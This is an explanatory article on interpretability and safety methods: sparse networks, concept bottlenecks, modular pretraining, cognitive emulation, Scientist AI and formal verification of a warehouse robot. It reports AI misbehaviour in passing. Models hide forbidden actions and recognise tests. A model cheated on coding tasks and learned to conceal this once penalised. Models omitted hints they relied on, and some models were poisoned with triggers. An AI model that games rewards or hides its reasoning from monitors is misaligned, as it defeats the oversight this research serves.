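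The team now picks a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a "proxy task", a test that stands in for the problem, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team tries simple methods first, and points to a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering with a single pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

Leo Gao defended full understanding soon afterwards, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compared it to a debugger, which lets programmers look inside a running program instead of guessing from its output. This would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For instance, a model might behave well because it is aligned or because it is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. One critic replied that if Gao would accept well-supported answers to particular questions, his goal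 was hardly different from the pragmatic one. The critic agreed that ambitious research might carry over better to very different future systems.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind the change. He argued that people who choose projects by their expected impact within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, because nobody can say in advance what those discoveries will lead to. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. He complained that most of AI safety no longer aims at the kind of insight that could solve alignment, though he later said he meant other parts of the field more than pragmatic interpretability. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements.

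History partly supports both sides. Carnot asked a practical question about steam engines, but his answer was far more general than any engine builder needed. Under DeepMind's rule, he could probably have asked the question but might have had to stop work early, because the team recommends limiting open-ended exploration, typically to two weeks, and then looking for a task on which to test the result.

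Anthropic's team pursued full understanding for longer than most, but it has now also moved away from that goal. It did so even though Cammarata had argued less than two months earlier that most neurons are readable as they stand. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

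Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported a similar trend in GPT-6 Astra. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. The team still does basic research, but it studies how a model reasons and generalises more than how each component works.

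### Which tests the tools pass

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict its behaviour, explain that behaviour in terms of the system's parts, change it without side effects, or guarantee it. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues find that many studies assume understanding a model makes it safer, but hardly anyone has tested this. Researchers also often accept an explanation because it sounds plausible. Barez and colleagues call better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems.

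The tools work best for explaining selected answers. The experiments with Dallas and the spider identify a step between question and answer and show that changing it changes the answer. The experiments don't explain everything else the model did, such as recognising that the prompt called for a number.

Developers' ability to predict how models will behave has improved less. Evidence that a model recognises tests gives them reason to distrust a good result, but they can't use it to work out how the model will behave in real use.

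Researchers can also use the tools to change a model's behaviour deliberately, at least for single answers. Barez and colleagues stress that this is much weaker evidence than it may seem, because an intervention can work even if the researchers have not correctly identified the mechanism. Few of these experiments check thoroughly for side effects.

None of the tools can guarantee anything about a large model, because a harmful mechanism could be in the reconstruction errors, the unexplained attention patterns or the activity outside the J-space. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

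## Training networks so that they come out readable

Every tool for reading large models leaves part of the model unexplained, partly because developers trained the model only to perform well. Some researchers therefore change the training itself to make the finished network easier to read, and accept worse performance or more computation. The main risk is that training moves the unreadable computation to places researchers don't examine.

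### An early warning

This seems to have happened in 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make each neuron respond to a single concept. They replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLPs with the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's input *x*ᵢ by

e^(*x*ᵢ) / (e^(*x*₁) + e^(*x*₂) + … + e^(*x*ₙ)).

This fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is far above the rest and close to 0 for the others. If two neurons receive 4 and 1, their outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 80 to 1. Because weak activations nearly vanish, training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

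In blind tests, people could interpret about 60 per cent of the neurons, up from about 35 per cent. But the new function also made the model perform worse, so the researchers added a step that rescales each layer's activations to a standard size, which restored its performance. Rescaling magnifies the patterns of many weak activations that the function suppresses. The researchers suspected that the model still used these patterns to carry concepts in superposition, so the change had probably made some concepts harder to find even though it made others clearer.

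### Removing most of the connections

A neuron in an ordinary, "dense" network is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used Python code to train small transformers that lack most of these connections. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The researchers start with a dense network. After each training step, they keep the largest weights, positive or negative, in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number of weights they keep, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough, so training selects the connections as well as their strengths.

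The researchers isolate a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. They search for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task while every other part stays fixed at its average activation. The search gives each part an on-off switch and adjusts the switches by a form of gradient descent, with a penalty for every part left on. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted code equally well.

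The clearest example is how the network closes a string in Python, where a string that opens with a double quote must also end with one. Suppose the network has read `print("hello`. One neuron in the first MLP fires at an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. If that signal is positive, the network becomes more likely to predict a double quote, and if it is negative, a single quote.

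The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), it still works on its own, and removing it makes the model fail at the task.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one square bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. If each mark counts as 1, one bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a simple list from a list within a list. But two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02, which is below the threshold. From this, the researchers predicted that the network would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a tidy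 diagram.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, but they could still only partly explain the one that tracks a variable's type.

### A hundred to a thousand times the computation

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of comparable ability. Better methods could reduce this, but some of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse network's few nonzero weights are too scattered to form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip does about a sixteenth as much arithmetic per second outside its block-multiplying units. Gao and colleagues therefore think weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

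When the researchers made a network wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and more readable. However, they struggled to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a comment on Leo Gao's summary, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

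Sparse networks might still help people study dense ones. Gao's team trained a sparse network together with a dense one, adding "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse network and carried the change across, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The team suggests training a sparse network this way only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

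### Whether the circuits are really there

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results on a model trained on simple English stories. Sparse networks again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But several tests suggested that the pruning used to find the circuits had partly created them.

One test used a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Ordinary training would not teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One attention head attended to the person's name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit.

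The most telling test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In every example used for pruning, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to Leo or by choosing the pronoun for the sex opposite to Mia's. If Peter replaces Mia, only the first method works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in such cases, so it can't have relied mainly on the second. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability in these cases.

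Pruning can mislead in this way because it can remove any combination of parts as long as the answer stays right. A rescaling step before the output then magnifies the weak signal that remains, much as rescaling did with the softmax linear unit. When the researcher kept the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits were much larger, but this did not reliably fix the problem.

The criticism concerns pruning rather than sparse training. It also applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication replaced the activations of removed parts with zero instead of their average, which made circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. Gao's team had already acknowledged that its circuits fail a stricter test, in which supposedly irrelevant parts can take any of their normal values. A promising remedy is to have an adversarial algorithm search for combinations of discarded parts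 whose removal breaks the circuit.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs meant to identify those places. One successful program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

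To test a program, the researchers keep the weight at the places the program picks and remove it everywhere else. The program passes only if this preserves at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect on the loss, while keeping the weight only at the other places preserves at most 25 per cent. It must also pick no more than half of all places.

The study's summary says that 12 to 31 per cent of the sparse models' nonzero weights have a short description of this kind. The share depends heavily on how strict the test is:

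| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the same figures as the middle column, 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. The strictest test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap, so the advantage of sparse models looks real. Most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still fail that test. Some of these may have a meaning that the programs can't express, because the programs use only nearby words. The weights that pass have a description of when they matter, but not of what they compute.

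### Forcing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then works out its answer using only those concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. In one of their examples, a network estimates features such as bone spurs from an X-ray of a knee, then grades the arthritis from those estimates. A doctor who sees that an estimate is wrong can correct it, and the grade changes accordingly.

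The concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. If a network gives bone spurs an estimate of 0.73, training may use the exact value to pass on something else that helps predict the grade, such as a hint of the patient's age. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites several studies in which it led to accurate answers with unfaithful explanations. The paper proposes having an existing model describe each image in words and training a separate classifier on the descriptions. Training the classifier can't change the describing model, so it can't add hidden signals to the descriptions. *Chat-CBM* (2025) similarly passes named concepts to a language model whose parameters stay fixed, and users can add, remove or correct concepts in words.

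Building a whole language model this way is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything people write about. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of language models, citing 2025 work by Sun and colleagues. Some designs add a side channel for whatever the named concepts miss. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that uses adversarial training to keep the named concepts out of this channel.

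The company Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that the company first built an automatic system to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its activations **h** into

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**.

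Here **k** is a weighted sum of arrows for the named concepts. **u** is a similar sum for about 100,000 "unknown" concepts that the model learns without labels, and **ε** is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of what **k**, **u** and **ε** contribute.

The three parts always add up to the original activations because **ε** is defined as whatever the concepts miss. This means information can bypass the named concepts, which training discourages by randomly dropping **ε**. In the finished model, **k** and **u** together account for about 88 per cent of the scores by size, but this figure includes concepts that nobody has named. Removing **ε** altogether would raise it to 100 per cent, but the company found in a comparison that this hurt performance too much, so it kept **ε**.

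Even a perfect split would explain only the last step. It would show which concepts favoured a word, but not how the transformer computed those concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

The drawbacks are modest compared with those of sparse weights. The concept parts make up about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters, and its average benchmark score is within roughly 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, the performance penalty did not grow with scale. At the end of the main training run, however, amplifying a concept brought it into the text more strongly than a prompt did but made the writing much worse. All these results come from the company's own tests of its product.

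### Knowledge that can be switched off

Developers may sometimes need to know only where a model keeps certain knowledge, so that they can remove it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the firm AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The method adds a small module to every MLP for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, the general network and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, but training always updates the module and only sometimes updates the general network. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. A developer can later delete the module for ordinary users and keep it for a trusted laboratory.

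The researchers scored each version by how far through training an ordinary model, trained on everything, had reached the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, the modular version scored 0.94 on general stories, which is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of the training. Separate models, each trained on filtered data, scored 0.96. On topics left switched on, the modular version scored 0.95 and the separate models scored 0.96.

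The model keeps some ability on a topic after the module for that topic is removed. Without the module for stories about deadlines, it still scored 0.61 on them. A model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, so most of the remaining ability probably comes from what these stories have in common with others.

The method also worked on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in a model with 800 million parameters. Restoring the removed knowledge by further training was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen it, at least for an attacker with only about half a million tokens of text. An older method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, failed this test. When the researchers removed half of the subject labels from the training data, the modules isolated knowledge better than filtering did, because filtering lets unlabelled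 virology text into the general model.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. When a subject was removed, larger models fell further behind their ordinary counterparts on it, though they still knew more about it than smaller models did. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and the researchers don't yet know how best to train a modular model to follow instructions. The modules give developers some control over what a model knows, but they don't show how it uses that knowledge.

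### What the price buys

The designs' drawbacks were measured in different units, but they seem smaller when a design makes less of the network readable. Sparse weights restrict every computation, Steerling's concepts restrict only the last step, and the modules restrict only where the network stores knowledge of a few subjects. This pattern is expected if training keeps whatever lowers the loss. A restriction that prevents a useful computation hurts performance, and one that does little harm may have left the network another way to do the computation. If a readable model seems to have only small drawbacks, it is therefore worth checking how well it performs when researchers block the parts they can't read.

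Making a network readable might not always require a trade-off. Cammarata's retrained image classifier is no larger than the original but far easier to read, so the original was harder to read than it needed to be. But Gao's team accepts that more capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. If so, no amount of extra computation during training would make the parts of a model that do those tasks readable.

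## Assembling AI from parts and steps that people specify

Developers who train a network to be readable still don't choose how it does its task. They could instead assemble a system from parts and decide what each part does and how the parts connect. Suppose an insurer wants to automate small claims. One language model reads the customer's letter and extracts the date and the amount. Ordinary code checks these against the policy, a second model drafts a reply, and an employee approves the payment. If the insurer pays the wrong amount, someone can check the records to see where the mistake occurred.

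### Cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation*, published by the London company Conjecture in February 2023, is the fullest proposal of this kind. It aims for "boundable" systems, meaning that people can work out in advance the limits of what a system can do. Nobody could do this for GPT-3, an early large language model, and people were still discovering new abilities in it long after its release.

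Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how. It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It took the idea from the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to bypass this protection have to mark the code that does so "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

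The other parts of the system would reason as people do. A chess program, for example, should play well for the same reasons a human does. It would need to copy the steps of human thought, but not the brain's neurons. Conjecture argued that people have long experience of what humans can and can't do, and that laws and institutions rely on those limits. A bank can require two employees to approve a large transfer because one employee usually can't hack or hypnotise the other. If an AI had human limits, such safeguards would still work.

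Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) proposes that developers build libraries of small programs for human-level tasks, use language models sparingly and keep a person involved. They would also avoid training a whole system end to end, because its goals would then come from a process that nobody understands. Conjecture expected the main remaining risk to be misuse by people.

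It also acknowledged that this was a slower route to powerful AI. It compared the approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took human experts a lot of work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which taught itself.

Conjecture withheld most technical details to avoid helping companies that were racing to build more powerful AI, which made its proposal hard to judge. Commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* asked for a concrete research path, and one called it a list of desirable properties rather than a research agenda. In March 2023, *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked what the building blocks were and whether the plan could work without governments banning the use of Magic. Someone replied promising a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and a reader later asked whether it was still coming.

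Some objections don't depend on the missing details. People are limited partly because they think slowly and can't be copied. A thousand copies of a human-level AI, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would do a million years of human thinking every year. Understanding what a system can do now may not show what it will do once it has learned more. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain couldn't say what the child would be able to do at 30. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that people know how to make even human institutions safe, since companies were racing to build dangerous AI.

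In reply to Conjecture's chess example, one amateur player said that he looks only a few moves ahead and mostly relies on an intuition he can't put into words, which he trained on many puzzles and games. He thought AlphaZero played in much the same way. Conjecture had itself counted much of human intuition as Magic. An AI could therefore play chess well in the way people do and be no easier to understand. Imitating human reasoning makes a system understandable only where people can explain their reasoning.

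By December 2024, when two of Conjecture's founders published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in their plan. The earlier phases included a new programming language with built-in access to language models. One inspiration was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, saving them and reusing them. People could read everything Voyager had learned, because it was all in code. But the collection soon became untidy, with programs called "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2" alongside a sensible one called "craftChest".

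Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, announced in March 2026 that the project was ending, and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. A small company's closure is weak evidence about whether the idea could work, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### From a trained network to Python

When people can't write a part themselves, they could train a network to do its job and then translate the network into code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method that does this automatically using recurrent networks, the same kind as in ARC's second-largest-number puzzles.

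Suppose the task is to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. MIPS first searches many network designs for the simplest one that does the task perfectly, then simplifies the trained network further, according to the institute's summary of the work by Michaud and colleagues.

Next, MIPS examines the network's memory. The neurons could hold almost any values, but on tasks like this their values tend to fall near one of a few points. In the addition example there might be two such points, one for "carry a 1" and one for "carry nothing". MIPS labels these states with whole numbers and describes them as a finite state machine, using a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. With two states and four possible pairs of digits, the table would have eight rows.

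Finally, MIPS searches for short formulas that fit the table. If the digits are *a* and *b* and the carry is *c*, it could find that the new digit is the remainder when *a* + *b* + *c* is divided by 2, and that the new carry is 1 when the sum is at least 2. MIPS writes these formulas as Python code. Anyone who reads the code can recognise the method taught in school and check all eight rows by hand.

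MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs from descriptions in words, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. MIPS did not learn from human-written code, so it could in principle find a method nobody had published.

The method depends on the memory having a small number of separate states. Transformers are much more complex, and their activations don't cluster as neatly. The table also grows very quickly, since a network that stores 30 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. For many tasks, such as recognising a face, there may be no short formula.

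### AI agents that translate networks

In 2026, researchers began giving this work to general-purpose AI models. A team at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small networks without training them, and could often tell what a network did from its weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day check of these results at the Alan Turing Institute.

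Researchers had Astra write a network of 20,486 weights that plays a version of Breakout. They then gave two AI agents the weights and the game's rules, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The agents could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each finished in about six minutes or less, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The code showed that the network predicts where the ball will land, moves the paddle there, and ignores the bricks.

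This was easier than translating a trained network, because Astra had designed the network as a program. Only about 4 per cent of the weights were nonzero, and many of those were so large that the neurons worked as on-off switches. A network trained to play the game uses nearly all of its weights. When the researchers trained networks on three new games, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed the rules, such as what each action did. In all 10 runs of another test, Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger.

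Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found similar limits when Claude Opus 5.5 had to interpret the weights of trained image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters without any tools. One classifier recognised types of land in satellite photos with 99.57 per cent accuracy, but Claude thought it classified photos of animals and assigned "frog" to the output favoured by a feature that fires most on trees. Claude seems to have guessed from CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photos that includes frogs. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, Claude still named CIFAR-10 as its best guess. Most of these results come from single runs, and an agent that could do calculations on the weights might have done better.

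Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could write a network for a task that has no obvious program. They asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, but did not let it see the images or train the network. Astra designed detectors for strokes and loops, as a person might, and its three networks identified 49.6 per cent of the digits correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82 per cent right, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7 per cent.

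For the games, however, the models' Python programs scored higher than the networks they wrote. So if a good program exists for a task, an AI may be able to write it, and then nobody needs a network. Tasks like reading handwriting still seem to need training, and the trained network is hard to understand.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose dividing AI up differently, by building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

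The system has two parts. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and the inference machine uses them to answer questions. It doesn't pick the best theory, but averages over all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

One use would be to check what other AIs do. Suppose an agent wants to run a script that frees up disk space. There is a 90 per cent chance that the script deletes only temporary files, in which case the risk of serious harm is 0.1 per cent. There is a 10 per cent chance that it also deletes the backups, in which case the risk is 80 per cent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 80, or about 8 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the script. A system that considered only the most likely theory, that the script deletes only temporary files, would have allowed it.

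The Scientist AI would also treat what people write as evidence rather than as something to imitate. If someone writes that a bridge is safe, the system would record that they wrote this and consider possible reasons, such as that the bridge is safe or that the writer was paid to say so.

Bengio and his colleagues argue that such a system could not have hidden goals. Given the data and some starting assumptions, each question has only one correct probability, so the system can't slant its answers toward a goal without making them less accurate. This is true of a perfectly trained system, but a real one would be a neural network that only approximates the right probabilities. People would need some other way to show that its errors don't serve a goal.

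A more common objection is that anyone could turn the system into an agent with a few lines of code. The code would query the system for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result back and repeat. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that companies would have strong reasons to do this, because an AI that acts is more useful than one that only advises. Today's market for AI agents suggests that he was right. With Bengio's design, a person would at least have chosen the goal, but society would need laws and security to deal with people who choose bad ones.

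### Whether written reasoning shows the real steps

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text showed how they reached the answer, people could already check an agent's steps by reading them. But Ameisen's team found a model writing out calculations it wasn't doing, so researchers have tried to measure how often people can trust the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint was almost certainly the reason, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

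These figures may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. Later in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave models hints that took some calculation to understand, and their written reasoning nearly always showed that they were using the hints. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without writing. Similarly, most people can add 2 and 3 in their heads but need paper to multiply two long numbers. Written reasoning should therefore be better at revealing a complicated plan than a simple bias.

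A model's written reasoning could also become less informative. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a model that cheated on programming tasks often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. When Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised it for writing this, the model learned to keep cheating without saying so. Developers could accidentally cause the same problem if they reward reasoning that looks good to users.

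Efficiency is another pressure, because words are a slow way for a model to store its intermediate results. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model to pass activations instead of words from one step of its reasoning to the next. The newest models also need to write less, as Anthropic has found with Claude Mythos 5.2. However, in December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale they studied had not made monitoring much harder.

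Even informative reasoning helps only people who can see it. Goworek and colleagues report that Astra's reasoning is hidden, so they had to rely on the design notes in its replies.

### When the parts are opaque

If the parts of a system are themselves large language models, people still have the problem of understanding and controlling each part. Leahy and Alfour admit that developers who build on a pretrained model can't know everything it contains, and that reverse engineering it seems hopeless. They suggest first training an "empty" language model that learns patterns but no facts, then adding facts one at a time while checking what the model infers from them. Conjecture couldn't afford to try this. Modular pretraining is a far more modest method that separates a few subjects from the rest of a model's knowledge.

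People can still limit what a part does when they don't understand how it works. The insurer may not know why its first model read £400 as £4,000. But if the model can return only a date and an amount, and the code rejects any amount above the policy's limit, the model can't cause a payment above that limit.

This works much less well for the model that writes letters. A letter can contain a false promise, or instructions that the employee doesn't notice but another AI reads. The insurer could allow only 20 standard letters, but then it would have little need for a language model. Parts that can produce more varied output tend to be more useful, but they are also harder to limit.

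Adding a second model to check the first helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 5 per cent of fraudulent claims, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.25 per cent. But two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same claims, so together they could still miss close to 5 per cent. The ordinary code that enforces the payment limit doesn't have this problem, because engineers can read it and may be able to prove that it works.

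## Proving what a system will do

An engineer can prove, without testing a single claim, that the insurer's payment limit works. Every possible amount is either within the limit or above it, and the code rejects any amount above the limit.

Formal verification extends this kind of reasoning to larger systems and has a computer check each step. It needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and whatever it interacts with, and a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. It also needs a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. If the model or the specification is wrong, a proof can pass the checker and still be useless.

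### A speed limit for a robot

Suppose a warehouse manager wants robots to move slowly near people. "Slowly" and "near" have no exact meaning, so someone has to choose numbers. The specification might be that whenever a person is within 2 metres of a robot, the robot's speed is at most 0.5 metres per second.

A small neural network sets the speed. It takes in the distance *d* to the nearest person, in metres, and outputs

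*v* = ReLU(*d*) − ReLU(*d* − 0.5) + ReLU(*d* − 2).

The engineer can't test every distance between 0 and 2 metres, but she can work out when each ReLU is zero. Up to 2 metres, the last term is zero. Below 0.5 metres, the middle term is zero as well, so *v* equals *d*, which is less than 0.5. From 0.5 to 2 metres, *v* is *d* − (*d* − 0.5), which is 0.5. The network's output therefore never exceeds 0.5 metres per second when someone is within 2 metres.

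Programs that verify networks work in a similar way. They first calculate a range for each neuron. Here the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the middle one between 0 and 1.5, so from these ranges alone the speed could be as high as 2. That estimate is too high because it ignores that both terms depend on the same distance. The program then splits the problem at 0.5 metres, where the middle neuron switches on, and recalculates the ranges for each part. Larger networks can require far more splitting. If 50 neurons could each be on or off, there may be more than 10¹⁵ cases.

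So far the engineer's proof covers only the speed that the network requests, but the robot's real speed also depends on its brakes. Suppose a person is 3 metres away and walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The robot is moving towards the person at the same speed, as the network requests at that distance, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second each second. Even with full braking, the robot needs one second to slow to 0.5 metres per second. By then it has travelled 1 metre and the person has walked 1.5 metres, so they are half a metre apart. The robot has broken the rule, although the proof about the network is correct.

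To prove that the robot obeys the rule, the engineer has to include the brakes and the person in the model. Let *r*(*v*) be how much closer the two could get while the robot slows from *v* to 0.5. In the example, *r*(1.5) is 2.5 metres. She defines a safety margin,

*m* = *d* − 2 − *r*(*v*),

and makes the robot brake fully when *m* reaches zero, and not speed up again until *m* is positive. During braking, *r*(*v*) shrinks at least as fast as *d* does, because *r*(*v*) already assumes that the person is walking straight at the robot. The margin therefore can't become negative before the robot has slowed to 0.5, so the robot is always slow enough by the time anyone is within 2 metres. Engineers call a quantity like *m* a barrier function.

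The proof relies on assumptions about the physical world. It assumes that the floor is dry enough for the brakes to work, that nobody runs, and that nobody steps out from behind a shelf. It also assumes that *d* is the true distance to the nearest person. To prove that when a second neural network finds people in camera images, someone would have to specify which arrangements of pixels show a person, and nobody knows how to do that.

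### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues turned this approach into a general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the warehouse, the world model covers the brakes and the person walking, and the specification is the 2-metre rule.

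The world model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the specification and use the worst case where the facts are uncertain. If people in the warehouse sometimes run at 5 metres per second, the engineer can put that figure into the model. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would then have to start braking when a person is 8 metres away instead of 4.5. This makes the robot safer but slower, and in a busy warehouse it might rarely reach full speed.

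In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose having AI write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and building hardware that won't run a program without a valid proof. No method can settle every question about every program, but an AI could write programs that are easier to prove correct.

The proposal depends on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find. It takes some trial and error to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. So people would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker can be a small program that people have verified.

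Tegmark gives a small example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. Software translated a network that adds numbers into Python code, as MIPS does. His team then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the network's training data.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligence "can't do what's provably impossible". But it can do anything the specification doesn't rule out. They give the example of an owner who wants an AI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. Each of these would need an exact definition. Definitions can go wrong even for simple tasks. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

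### What verifiers have proved about networks

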